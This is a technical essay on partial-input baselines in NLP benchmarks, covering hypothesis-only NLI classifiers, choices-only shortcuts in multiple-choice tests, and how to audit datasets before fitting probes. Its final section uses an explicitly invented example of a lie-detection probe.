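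The team tested whether the traces were informative about the models' choices. The models usually gave the same answer with and without reasoning, and GPT-5 could tell from a trace which option the model had picked more than 90 percent of the time. When the team altered the options, for example by duplicating the correct one, the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. But a model that picked an option first and justified it afterwards could pass all of these tests, and the agreement between answers with and without reasoning fits that explanation rather well.

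Changing the options gives better evidence of whether a model uses a particular cue. One ARC question asks what could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the engine, the only option not found in a kitchen. When the team replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, Gemini chose the glass bottle. It therefore probably did pick the engine because the other options were all kitchen items.

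### BenchMarker's two-part rule

*BenchMarker* turns the distinction between shallow cues and guessed questions into an automatic check. Three large models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) see the options, choose one and guess the question. GPT-5 then judges whether the guess matches the real question. The rule flags an item as having a shortcut only if both of these hold, by a majority vote of the three models:

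1. the model picks the right option without the question;
2. the question it guesses does not match the real one.

In the paper's example, the options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, and the right answer is the soda can. A model might choose the can because soda is the only drink listed. If it then guesses that the question was about drinks, the guess doesn't match the real question, so the rule flags the item. Another model might reason that the other three things are hard to dispose of, guess that the question was about recycling, and choose the can for that reason. That guess matches, so the rule doesn't flag the item, because the model has in effect answered the real question.

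The rule flags far fewer items than choices-only accuracy would suggest:

| Benchmark | Solved from the options (%) | Flagged as shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 84 | 14 |
| TruthfulQA | 83 | 6 |
| ARC | 55 | 6 |
| MMLU | 49 | 9 |
| SuperGPQA | 27 | 10 |

The paper concludes that choices-only accuracy overstates how common shortcuts are. To check GPT-5, the automatic judge, an annotator compared guessed and real questions for 271 items. GPT-5 agreed with the annotator on 82 percent of them, whereas labeling every item unflawed would have matched the annotator on 64 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. A second annotator agreed with the first on 84 percent of a sample of 50, about the same rate as GPT-5.

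This agreement is only about whether two questions match. The annotators didn't check whether the flagged items contain a usable cue or whether the other items lack one.

The rule probably misses some shortcuts, because its prompt asks for the answer before the question. A model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink, then look for a question with that answer. A question about recycling would be an obvious guess, and the rule would pass the item even though the model had used the shallow cue. The judge is also lenient, since it accepts a guessed question if somebody who could answer it could probably answer the real one.

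HellaSwag is a good reason to doubt the low figures. The rule flags only 14 percent of its items, but a fine-tuned model gets 87 percent right from the endings alone. The scene's subject is usually clear from the endings, so a model can pick the most natural-sounding ending and still get one that fits the scene.

The rule can also flag items that have no shortcut. A model that picks at random among four options will be right a quarter of the time, and if it also guesses the question wrong, the item meets both conditions. The majority vote makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it, especially if the three models tend to make the same guesses. Repeating the test with the options in a different order would remove some of the lucky guesses.

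## What a high partial-input score does and does not show

A high score from a hypothesis-only classifier shows only that the hypotheses in the dataset predict the labels. People often also conclude that annotation artifacts are the reason and that models trained on the full pairs rely on those artifacts, but the score does not establish either claim.

The accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier does not show whether a full-input model, which also sees the premise, relies on the hypothesis alone. That depends on how the full-input model's answers change when the premise changes and the hypothesis stays the same. The two are different models, and the full-input model can also learn from the premise.

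### Artifact or legitimate knowledge

To decide whether a cue is an artifact, researchers have to find out what the classifier learned, which may include useful knowledge. Poliak and colleagues' hypothesis-only model did well on SPR partly because some hypotheses can be judged without the premise. For example, a hypothesis that a campaign is sentient is false regardless of the premise. Similarly, a language model that sees only the answer options may reject one because it is false, or may infer the missing question.

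It helps to check whether the cue still predicts the label in examples collected in a different way. A claim that a campaign is sentient would still be false, but "sleeping" would probably stop predicting contradiction if the premises described photos of bedrooms.

The same word can be an artifact for one model and useful evidence for another. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the word "animal" in a hypothesis is often part of a real inference, such as from a premise that mentions a dog. A full-input model can learn that inference, but a hypothesis-only classifier isn't given the premise, so it can only learn that workers tended to write "animal" when they needed a true sentence.

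### The case for reliance

Gururangan and colleagues argued that full-input models do exploit artifacts. They split each test set into an easy subset, which their fastText classifier labelled correctly without the premise, and a hard subset, which it got wrong. They trained three leading NLI models of the time on the ordinary training data and tested them on both subsets. The table gives accuracy in percent, using the matched test set for MultiNLI.

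| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI, all | MultiNLI, easy | MultiNLI, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 85.3 | 55.8 |
| ESIM | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 86.2 | 59.3 |
| DIIN | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |

The three SNLI figures for DIIN, the best of these models, are enough to work out the share s of hard examples:

86.5 = 93.4(1 − s) + 72.7s

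s = (93.4 − 86.5) / (93.4 − 72.7) = 6.9 / 20.7 = 1/3

This agrees with fastText's error rate of 33 percent.

Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts" and that most of their success comes from easy examples. DIIN's accuracy on SNLI is 20.7 points higher on easy examples than on hard ones, which is better evidence of this reliance than the share of its correct answers that are on easy examples. That share is about 72 percent, but easy examples make up 67 percent of the test set, so a model that did equally well on both subsets would have a share of 67 percent.

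Even so, DIIN can't have ignored the premise altogether. A model that used only what fastText had learned would get every hard example wrong, but DIIN got 72.7 percent of them right. Its overall accuracy is also almost 15 points above that of the best hypothesis-only classifiers, which reach about 72 percent. It remains unclear how often a cue in the hypothesis led DIIN to the wrong answer despite the premise.

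### Other reasons for the gap

The hard subset consists of the examples a partial-input classifier got wrong, so it may differ from the easy subset in ways unrelated to reliance, such as its mix of labels. If the classifier nearly always answers "neutral", most of its errors will be entailments and contradictions, and a full-input model that is weaker on those labels will do worse on the hard subset. This isn't a problem for SNLI. Vu, Greco and colleagues (2018), in *Grounded Textual Entailment*, count 1,058 entailments, 1,135 contradictions and 1,068 neutral pairs in the hard subset, which is nearly as balanced as the full test set.

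Wrong or debatable labels are more of a concern. The majority label of an SNLI test pair can differ from the label the writer intended. The wording of the hypothesis will still suit the writer's label, so a hypothesis-only classifier will tend to get the pair wrong, which places it in the hard subset. Vu and colleagues give an example they consider mislabeled. The premise describes a muzzled greyhound running around a track, the hypothesis is "The dog is racing other dogs", and the label is entailment. The other dogs are an added detail, which is typical of neutral hypotheses.

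They checked the labels of 527 test pairs, 176 of them hard. In the whole sample, they judged 7 percent of entailments, 16 percent of contradictions and 2 percent of neutral pairs to be wrong. They give 6, 10 and 1 percent for the hard pairs, but it isn't clear whether these are percentages of the hard pairs or of the whole sample. In the first case, the hard pairs have a slightly lower share of wrong labels than the sample as a whole. In the second, about 17 percent of the hard pairs have wrong labels, compared with 4 percent of the easy ones.

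The higher estimate fits better with the paper's statement that significantly more labels in the hard subset become wrong once the reader sees the photo. If that estimate is right, a model that answered every pair correctly would score about 83 percent on the hard subset and 96 percent on the easy one, a 13-point gap without any reliance on artifacts.

Examples that models get wrong are often ones that people disagree about. *MERGE* (2025) found 30 problems from SNLI and MultiNLI that all of its NLI models got wrong, and annotators had disagreed substantially on 66 percent of them. In one, the premise says that two people are signing copies of books, and the hypothesis says they are signing their latest novel. Three of five annotators called this entailment, although the premise doesn't imply that the book is their latest. The same kind of ambiguity could lower scores on the hard subset,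 though these 30 problems are not that subset.

A model that has never trained on SNLI can't have learned its cues, so the gap between its scores on easy and hard examples would measure how much harder the hard ones are in themselves. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) tested models on 276 easy and 285 hard examples. A RoBERTa model fine-tuned for NLI scored 98.9 percent on the easy examples and 83.1 percent on the hard ones, while GPT-4o scored 96.3 and 85.6 percent. At face value, GPT-4o's 10.7-point gap suggests that much of RoBERTa's 15.8-point gap comes from the examples themselves rather than from learned cues.

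GPT-4o is a doubtful control, though. *MorphNLI* (2025) argues that SNLI has probably leaked into its training data and that GPT-4o has learned some of the dataset's artifacts. A language model whose training data is known to exclude SNLI would be a better control. Ignatev and colleagues also tried a much weaker method, which generates a picture from the premise and ranks the hypotheses by their similarity to it. With one picture generator, it scored about 70 percent on both subsets, so the hard examples aren't harder for every method.

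Some hard examples contain a cue to the wrong label, while others contain no cue and fastText just guessed wrong. Only examples with a misleading cue test whether a model can find the right label despite it. Liu and colleagues count an example as hard only if all the strong word patterns in its hypothesis point to wrong labels, and as easy only if they all point to the right one. Under this stricter definition, the easy and hard subsets together contain just 2,087 of SNLI's roughly 10,000 test pairs.

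### Editing the premise

A more direct test of reliance is to keep the hypothesis and edit the premise so that the correct label changes. A model that relies on the hypothesis will keep its answer, while one that uses the premise should change it. Srikanth and Rudinger built 600 such examples in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*.

Half of the examples came from SNLI's test set. In one contradiction, the premise describes a girl walking an ox in a green field, and the hypothesis describes a girl riding her ox in a desert. The researchers changed the premise so that the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes the label entailment. They edited 50 pairs for each of the six possible label changes. One author wrote the edits, and the other labelled the results without seeing the intended label. Cohen's kappa was 0.78, which for three equally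 common labels means they agreed on about 85 percent of pairs.

The table shows how often a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI data gave the new label.

| Original label | Changed to entailment (%) | Changed to neutral (%) | Changed to contradiction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | – | 76 | 76 |
| Neutral | 42 | – | 78 |
| Contradiction | 90 | 78 | – |

The other 300 examples are from δ-SNLI, a dataset in which a third sentence, the update, makes a hypothesis more or less likely. The edits changed only the hypothesis, not the premise or the update. For example, the update "Blackout curtains cover the windows" weakens the hypothesis that a concert is at night but strengthens the hypothesis that it is during the day. RoBERTa got 76 percent right when the edit turned a weakener into a strengthener and 75 percent when it did the reverse.

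A model that always followed the artifacts would get nearly all of these examples wrong. A bag-of-words model given the full input scored only 16 percent on the SNLI examples and 24.3 percent on the others, so simple word counts weren't enough to solve them. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high partial-input score is a warning that full-input models might be ignoring the context, but doesn't prove that they are.

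That conclusion is fair, but the "they don't" in the title goes too far. RoBERTa averaged 73 percent on the edited SNLI pairs, compared with 91 percent on the ordinary test set. The paper describes RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70 percent, but it was 42 percent when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, and the model still mostly answered "neutral" on those pairs. Debatable edits may explain some of the errors. RoBERTa also probably kept relying on added details and stated motives, which are strong cues to neutral, even after the premise had confirmed them. The accuracies are also the best of five training runs, so a typical run would do somewhat worse.

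The selection rule may have made the test easier. An example qualified if either the hypothesis-only RoBERTa or the full-input bag-of-words model had labelled it correctly, so some of the hypotheses may contain no cue that the hypothesis-only model could use. Restricting the results to pairs that the hypothesis-only model labelled correctly with high confidence would be more informative. The study also covers only one fairly small model and two datasets built from the same photo captions.

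### Swapping in an unrelated premise

Editing by hand is slow, so Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) automated the idea in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* by replacing each premise with a random one from the same dataset. An unrelated premise should make nearly every pair neutral. For pairs that a model had labelled entailment or contradiction, they counted how often the model's label changed after the swap.

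When the premise had nothing to do with the hypothesis, fine-tuned models changed their answers 97 to 100 percent of the time on RTE, a small NLI dataset with only two labels. On MultiNLI the range was 47 to 82 percent, or 64 to 82 percent without one model that had barely learned the task. So the MultiNLI models often kept their answers despite the unrelated premise.

This looks like strong evidence that models rely on MultiNLI's hypotheses, but they may instead have learned to answer "contradiction" when two sentences have little in common. Vu and colleagues note that some contradictions in SNLI are just unrelated sentences, such as one about a surfer and one about a woman trying to sleep, and MultiNLI was built in much the same way. Judging whether the sentences are related requires reading the premise, yet the test counts an unchanged "contradiction" as a failure to do so. RTE has no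 separate contradiction label, which may be part of the reason its scores are so much higher. Reporting MultiNLI's entailment and contradiction predictions separately would help settle this.

Elazar and colleagues also compared these results with partial-input scores. When the partial-input baseline gained less than 10 points over the majority baseline, nearly all models responded to the swap. Larger gains did not reliably predict whether models would respond. Reading-comprehension models changed their answers more than 95 percent of the time, even though partial-input baselines gained 32 to 71 points on their datasets. Some of those gains may be too high, because the question-only test inserted the answer into a random passage, where it could have stood out.

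The random swap doesn't work on every dataset. Elazar and colleagues left out SNLI because "neutral" was correct for only 70 percent of the 50 swapped pairs they checked. Many SNLI captions describe a man or a woman doing something, so a random premise can easily seem to describe the same person as the hypothesis and contradict it.

Ignatev and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing every SNLI premise with "Something is happening." A careful reader would then call nearly every pair neutral and match about a third of the original labels in both the easy and hard subsets. RoBERTa matched 51.4 percent in the easy subset and 28.1 percent in the hard one, so the hypothesis clearly influenced its answers. But as with blank premises, RoBERTa may fall back on the hypothesis only when the premise is uninformative.

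Comparing a model before and after training is a good way to separate reliance on a cue from the difficulty of the examples, because the test examples stay the same. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) compared large language models before and after fine-tuning on NLI data. Entailed hypotheses tend to use words that are more common than those in their premises, and the study found that fine-tuning made models depend more on this pattern. The fine-tuned models did poorly on examples that went against it. This cue involves both sentences, so a hypothesis-only baseline would detect only part of it, but the same comparison would work for cues in the hypothesis.

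There is less evidence for NLI data written by language models. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* acknowledges that it is unclear how much the strong cues in such data harm full-input models. Editing the premises in those datasets would be an obvious next step.

### Rankings on multiple-choice tests

A benchmark could rank models wrongly if some of them score well by using cues in the answer options. Balepur and Rudinger tested this by pairing questions that have the same two options but different answers. For example, "the sun" might be right for one question and "the rain" for the other. Each option is right once and wrong once in every pair, so a model that uses only the options can't do better than chance.

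They made these pairs from existing questions in six commonsense datasets. Two questions could form a pair if the right answer to each was close in meaning to a wrong option of the other, which kept the wrong options plausible. An algorithm then found the largest set of pairs that used no question twice, giving 820 questions.

The 12 language models tested ranked almost the same on these questions as on the original ones. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.88 with five solved examples in the prompt and 0.91 with ten. These values mean that only three or four of the 66 possible pairs of models changed order.

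Balepur and Rudinger conclude that none of the models is a "choices-only cheater". The rankings support a narrower conclusion, that no model gained much more from the options than the others. If every model relied on the options to a similar extent, they would all do worse on the new questions and the ranking could stay the same. One could test for this by comparing accuracy on the new questions with accuracy on the same questions with one of the original wrong options beside the right answer. Both versions would have two options, so lower accuracy on the new questions would suggest that the original wrong options had been helping.

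The new questions also don't represent the original benchmark very well. Physical IQa supplied 1,838 of the 7,611 original questions but only 4 of the 820 new ones. The models date from 2023 and 2024 and had no training in following instructions or reasoning at length.

In *Test-Time Reasoners*, Balepur and colleagues compared newer models' accuracy with and without the question. On ARC and MMLU, the models did much better with the question, so they can't have relied only on the options. GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R did only slightly better with the question on SuperGPQA when they answered without reasoning, but reasoning widened the gap.

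The small gap is a reason to suspect that these models relied on the options, but it isn't proof. A model could get different questions right in the two conditions and still have similar total scores. Researchers should check whether the model chooses the same options in both conditions, and then test it on paired questions like those of Balepur and Rudinger.

### Which claims need another test

The table applies to cases where the partial-input score beats the majority baseline by more than chance would explain, on test examples that share no sources with the training data.

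| Subject | Claim | Does a high score establish it? | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Part of the input predicts many of the labels | Yes | None |
| Dataset | The cause is an annotation artifact | No | Identify the cue and check whether it still predicts the label in data collected another way |
| Trained model | A model could reach the partial-input score without the full input | Yes | None |
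| Trained model | This model relies on the cue | No | Keep the cue, edit the rest so that the correct label changes, and count how often the model keeps its old answer |
| Trained model | The cue explains the model's lower accuracy on hard examples | No | Recheck the labels and compare with a model that has never seen the dataset |
| Benchmark ranking | A model that ignores the question could beat guessing | Yes | None |
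| Benchmark ranking | Some models rank higher because they exploit the options more | No | Rank the models again on paired questions with the same options and different answers |
| Benchmark ranking | The options inflate every model's score | No | Compare accuracy on the paired questions with accuracy on the same questions with original wrong options, keeping the number of options equal |

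## What a low partial-input score does not rule out

Feng and colleagues argue that a dataset is not necessarily sound when a hypothesis-only classifier does no better than the majority baseline, though people often conclude that it is. The low score means only that this classifier, with this training data, found no usable pattern in the hypothesis. There could still be a trivial pattern in the premise, or one that appears only when a model sees both parts together.

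### Two datasets that pass the test

To demonstrate this, Feng and colleagues made two modified versions of SNLI. For one, they made three copies of every example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. For instance, the hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction".

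Every hypothesis now occurs equally often with each label, so P(y | h) is 1/3 for all three labels. Even the best possible hypothesis-only classifier would get only a third of the examples right, while a full-input model could get them all right from the one-word premise. A premise-only baseline would reveal the problem.

The other version hides the label from both single-part baselines. Each premise gets one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis gets one of B, D and F. The two words together determine the label:

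| Word in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each label occurs once in every row and once in every column. If the nine pairs are equally common, knowing only that the premise contains A, or only that the hypothesis contains B, leaves all three labels equally likely. But when the premise contains A and the hypothesis contains B, the label is always entailment.

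Adding code words to ordinary SNLI sentences wouldn't bring a hypothesis-only classifier down to chance, because the hypotheses would still contain words like "sleeping" and "nobody". Feng and colleagues therefore also describe a stricter version in which the nine pairs of code words are the whole dataset. In that version, the premise-only and hypothesis-only baselines both score at chance, and a full-input model can get every example right.

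### The same result in terms of information

Mutual information, written I(Y; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about the label Y. It is zero if X and Y are independent, and it can't exceed H(Y), the total uncertainty about the label. With three equally common labels, H(Y) is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If X₁ is the code word in the premise and X₂ the one in the hypothesis, then

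I(Y; X₁) = I(Y; X₂) = 0

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = H(Y) ≈ 1.58 bits

Griffith and Koch (2012), in *Quantifying synergistic mutual information*, call information synergistic if it is in the combination but in none of the parts. Their standard example is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which outputs 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The two bits together determine the output, but neither alone helps predict it.

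Liang, Ling and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Learning Without Labeled Multimodal Data*, explain why testing the parts separately can't measure synergy. They use a decomposition that goes back to Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

R is the information about the label that both parts share, U₁ and U₂ are the information unique to each part, and S is the synergy. R, U₁ and U₂ depend only on how each part relates to the label, so researchers can calculate them from data in which every example has a label but only one of its parts. S depends on the label and both parts jointly, and single-part baselines never use the parts together, so their scores can't determine S.

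An ideal NLI dataset would also have high synergy. Neither sentence would reveal the label, but the two together would settle it, which gives the same values as the code words. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) describes VQA 2.0, the version of VQA with added photos, as balanced so that only synergy can give the answer. That was the aim, but the description is slightly too strong, since a question-only model could still answer many of the questions. Low single-part scores therefore can't distinguish a dataset that requires reading from one that a nine-entry lookup table can solve. Mutual information can't either, because it doesn't measure how hard it is to work out the label from the input.

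### One noun from the premise

Real datasets don't contain code words, so Feng and colleagues also looked for a combined cue in the original SNLI. They trained BERT on each hypothesis plus the last noun of its premise. Accuracy rose from 70.1 percent with the hypothesis alone to 74.6 percent. BERT reached 88.3 percent with both full sentences, so adding a single noun closed about a quarter of the gap.

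They report that the noun solves 15 percent of the hard examples, meaning those that their hypothesis-only BERT got wrong. This equals the net gain divided by the baseline's errors:

(74.6 − 70.1) / (100 − 70.1) = 4.5 / 29.9 ≈ 0.15

The net gain is the share of examples that became right minus the share that became wrong. If adding the noun also made BERT get some easy examples wrong, BERT must have solved more than 15 percent of the hard ones. The net figure is still fairer to report, because two hypothesis-only classifiers trained with different random seeds would each solve some examples that the other missed. The gain is probably not luck. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* (Asael, Ziegler and Belinkov, 2021) reports 70.8 percent for its own hypothesis-only BERT on SNLI, with a margin of only 0.6 points.

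Feng and colleagues call the noun an artifact because it appears useless to human readers. In one of their examples, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera, and the hypothesis is that he is crying. BERT predicted "entailment" from the hypothesis alone and "contradiction" once the word "camera" was added. The training examples that BERT represented most similarly included other captions of children smiling at cameras, paired with false hypotheses about crying. But a person who had to guess might use the same clue, since people tend to smile at cameras, even though a camera doesn't rule out crying.

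Their other example is harder to call an artifact. The premise is "Little boy playing with his toy train", the hypothesis is "A boy is playing with toys", and the extra word is "train". A little boy's train is usually a toy, so the word is reasonable evidence for the hypothesis. For some pairs, the last noun of the premise is nearly enough to determine the label. In the example from SNLI's instructions, the premise about two dogs ends with "field", which is a good reason to doubt that the pets are sitting on a couch.

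The 4.5 points are therefore probably a mixture of artifacts and ordinary evidence. One could estimate the proportions by asking people to label hypotheses with and without the noun. If their accuracy rose about as much as BERT's, most of the gain would come from evidence that any reader could use. Either way, BERT didn't need to read the premise to get these examples right, and the hypothesis-only score didn't reveal that.

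### Patterns the classifier misses

A low score can also underestimate how well the labels can be predicted from the part that the classifier did see. In *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), a hypothesis-only BERT scored 61.8 percent on SNLI, more than eight points below the two BERT scores above. The dataset and the type of model were the same, so the difference probably comes from training.

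*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* reports a similar score, 61.6 percent, for ELECTRA-Small, a small encoder. It proposes using this score instead of the majority baseline, on the grounds that any accuracy between 33.3 and 61.6 percent probably comes from spurious correlations. The proposal is sensible, but the cutoff depends on the classifier and would be about ten points higher with RoBERTa.

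Too little training data can also produce a low partial-input score, as may have happened with the four smallest NLI datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested. A classifier can need far more data to learn cues that combine words than to learn single-word cues. With three code words per sentence, it has nine pairs to learn. With a thousand per sentence, it would have a million, and most of those pairs might never occur in training.

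Sometimes the cue is in a part that nobody tested. Qiu and colleagues note that earlier audits of fact-checking data focused on the claims and overlooked the evidence. They trained DeBERTa on a version of SciFact whose inconclusive examples use unrelated passages as evidence, and it learned to recognize those examples almost perfectly. It then recognized only 22 percent of the inconclusive examples that people had checked, so it had apparently learned only to detect a change of topic.

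The untested part may be outside the text. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake-news corpus, includes a baseline that uses only the metadata.

### Adding the other part a little at a time

Researchers can look for combined cues by running a nested series of baselines, each given a little more of the input. They start with each part alone, then add something small from the other part, such as its length, one of its words or the words that the two parts share. They should add a bit of the premise to the hypothesis and, separately, a bit of the hypothesis to the premise. If the type of classifier and the training examples stay the same, any real increase in score must come from the added information. A clear drop would suggest poor training, as with the reading models that scored lower when given the passage.

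Length is easy to test. *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2020) trained a classifier on only the lengths of the two sentences and got 41.3 percent on MultiNLI, about six points above the majority baseline. It also lists simple overlap measures from earlier research, including the percentage of hypothesis words that occur in the premise and whether the whole hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise.

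Asael and colleagues tested overlap alone by hiding every word that didn't occur in both sentences. A classifier still got 56.3 percent right on MultiNLI. They argue that an NLI model should do no better than chance when given only the shared words. That seems too strict, because a sentence that follows from another often repeats some of its words, in natural writing as well as in crowdsourced data.

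No single study ran the whole series on SNLI and MultiNLI, so the table arranges results from several studies in order. The classifier with "overlap and length" is from He and colleagues. It receives the hypothesis's words, grouped by whether they also occur in the premise, along with a measure of overlap, the difference in length and whether there is a negation.

| What the classifier sees | Source | SNLI (%) | MultiNLI (%) |
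|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority baseline) | He and colleagues | 34.2 | 35.4 |
| Hypothesis | Asael and colleagues | 70.8 | 59.8 |
| Hypothesis and last noun of the premise | Feng and colleagues | 74.6 | – |
| Hypothesis words, overlap and length | He and colleagues | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| All words of both sentences, without their order | He and colleagues | 81.2 | 66.1 |
| Both sentences in full | Asael and colleagues | 90.5 | 84.1 |

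Overlap and length add about six points to the hypothesis-only score on each dataset. This could be an underestimate, because the hypothesis-only scores come from BERT, while the classifier with overlap features is much simpler. With the hypothesis-only scores from He and colleagues, the increase would be 15 points on SNLI and 13 on MultiNLI, but their BERT scored unusually low. A proper series would avoid this uncertainty by using one type of classifier at every step.

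A high score is weaker evidence of a defect for baselines later in the series. He et al. make this point about their classifier that receives all the words but not their order. The words alone can still suggest what a sentence means, as with the scrambled sentences from COPA.

### Why no series can certify a dataset

Even a careful series of partial-input baselines can miss a cue that matters. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,419 training pairs in MultiNLI whose hypotheses use only words from the premise, and 89 percent of these pairs are entailments. They then wrote templates for pairs that break this pattern, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" with the hypothesis "The doctor paid the actor". Four models trained on MultiNLI mostly scored below 10 percent on pairs like these, where guessing would score 50 percent.

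Those 2,419 pairs are about 0.6 percent of MultiNLI's training set. A baseline that had learned this one rule and otherwise guessed would barely beat the majority baseline, so accuracy on the whole dataset is a poor way to find such rare cues. Even so, the models behaved as if they had learned the rule.

The choice of what to add also matters. If the premises and hypotheses of SNLI began with the code words above, a hypothesis-only model could solve every example when also given the first word of the premise, but giving it the last noun instead would not expose the code words. A researcher who didn't know about the code words would have no particular reason to try the first word.

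Even if no single word or pair of words predicts the label, a model may still be able to solve the dataset with a shortcut. Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, give a toy sentiment dataset with four training examples. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. A model could get all four right by learning what "not" means or by memorizing the four pairs. If it memorized them, it would probably call "not very good" positive because it contains "very good".

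*UNMASK* (2026) defines an artifact as an attribute that changes how likely a label is. By that definition, a search through single words would find no artifacts in the toy dataset, but a search through pairs of words would find some. The same problem can occur with combinations of any size. Suppose the label depends on whether the number of ones among k random bits is odd or even. All k bits together determine the label, but any k − 1 of them are useless for predicting it.

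Extending the series to larger combinations doesn't solve this, because the last step is the full input, which ought to predict the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky show that if a dataset were balanced for every combination of words up to the length of its longest text, a model would have nothing left to learn. Researchers therefore have to stop before the full input and decide which partial inputs contain too little information to do the task legitimately. Feng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list every shortcut a model could use. They argue that anyone who could write down all the necessary tests would already have a rule-based system that solves the task.

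## Auditing a probing dataset before fitting a probe

Researchers can check a probing dataset in much the same way as an NLI dataset, except that the full text is expected to carry the label, since activations can't hold more information about a property than the text they come from. If Z is the property, X the text and H the activations of a network with fixed weights, then

I(Z; H) ≤ I(Z; X)

This is the data-processing inequality, which Garg uses to put an upper limit on what any probe can find. The useful question is how easily a classifier can get the label from the text.

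It is easy to detect the word "not" in a sentence, but deciding whether "Kraków is in Poland" is true takes some knowledge of geography. Properties of the network, such as whether it will answer a question correctly, should be even harder to predict from the text, because they also depend on the network's weights, which a text classifier doesn't have. If simple word counts still predict which answers will be right, the label must be related to something much easier to detect, such as the topic.

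### The steps

The audit starts by defining the property precisely. "Deception" could mean that someone told the model to lie, that its answer is false, or that it gave an answer it represents as false. A model that is told to lie but gives the right answer is deceptive under the first definition but not the second, so the researcher has to choose a definition before labelling anything.

The next step is to list the parts of each item. In chat data, these are usually the system prompt (general instructions to the model), the question, the answer and the template that holds them together. In grammar data, they are a marked span of words and the rest of the sentence. The list should include everything that can affect the activations the probe uses. In a model that processes text from left to right, this means all the text up to and including the token where the researcher takes the activations.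 The list should also include length.

The researcher then decides which parts of each example may legitimately reveal the label. For a claim that a network recognizes false statements, the statement has to reveal the label, but its length and template shouldn't. Garg chooses the simple inputs based on the scientific question, not the probe scores, and uses a nested series when no single choice is obvious. The researcher should write this decision down before fitting the probe, because almost any cue can seem legitimate once a good score depends on it.

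The researcher then trains text-only baselines on each part and on the whole text. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a good basic recipe, which it used for a probe that separates safe from unsafe prompts. It fitted a logistic regression to each prompt's TF-IDF features, which count each word but give less weight to words found in most prompts. It repeated this with pairs of adjacent words added, and with sequences of three to five characters in place of words. It also tested the number of characters alone. The probe was also a logistic regression, so it differed from the baselines only in its input. The character sequences did best, and the paper used their score as its baseline.

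*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* points out that a high score from a simple linear classifier can't come from sophisticated inference. A fine-tuned encoder, by contrast, may detect false statements by using facts it learned in training.

Finally, the baselines have to use the same data splits, labels and metric as the probe. If the researcher dropped ambiguous items or merged two labels before fitting the probe, the baselines need the same changes. If the probe predicts a numeric property and is scored by R², the share of the property's variance that it predicts, that score can't be compared with a baseline classifier's accuracy on the same property split into two classes.

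### An invented audit

Suppose a researcher wants a probe that detects lying. She asks a language model 1,000 factual questions twice, once with the system prompt "Answer truthfully" and once with "Answer with a convincing lie". She labels the 2,000 answers honest or lying according to the prompt. A linear probe on the activations at the last token of each answer classifies 97 percent of the answers correctly. She then trains text-only baselines on the same five folds as the probe, with both answers to each question in the same fold. All numbers in this example are invented.

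| What the text-only classifier sees | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (majority baseline) | 50 |
| System prompt | 100 |
| Question | 50 |
| Length of the answer | 64 |
| Answer | 85 |
| Whole text | 100 |

The prompt-only classifier scores 100 percent because the instruction sets the label. The probe's 97 percent therefore shows only that the activations distinguish the two prompts. A network that carried the word "lie" forward to the end of the answer could produce the same score. Trying a different probe or layer wouldn't help, because the problem is in the labels. She has to label the answers by their content and include enough cases in which the instruction and the answer disagree.

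The question-only score is exactly 50 percent because each question occurs once with each label, and the classifier must give both copies the same label, so it gets one of them right. This rules out topic as a cue. If she had assigned the answers to folds at random, the score could have fallen below 50, because a classifier that learned to associate a question's words with "honest" in training would mislabel the lying copy in the test set. A score well below chance therefore suggests that the dataset was split badly.

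The answer-only score of 85 percent shows that the lies differ from the honest answers in wording. The classifier only counts words and was not trained on the test questions, so it is very unlikely to be checking facts. Its weights show that "actually" and "in fact" are typical of lies, which are also longer. She can't yet say that a probe on the answers has found anything beyond the different wording this model uses for lies when given this prompt. Asking for answers in a fixed format, such as a single name or number, would remove most of the difference.

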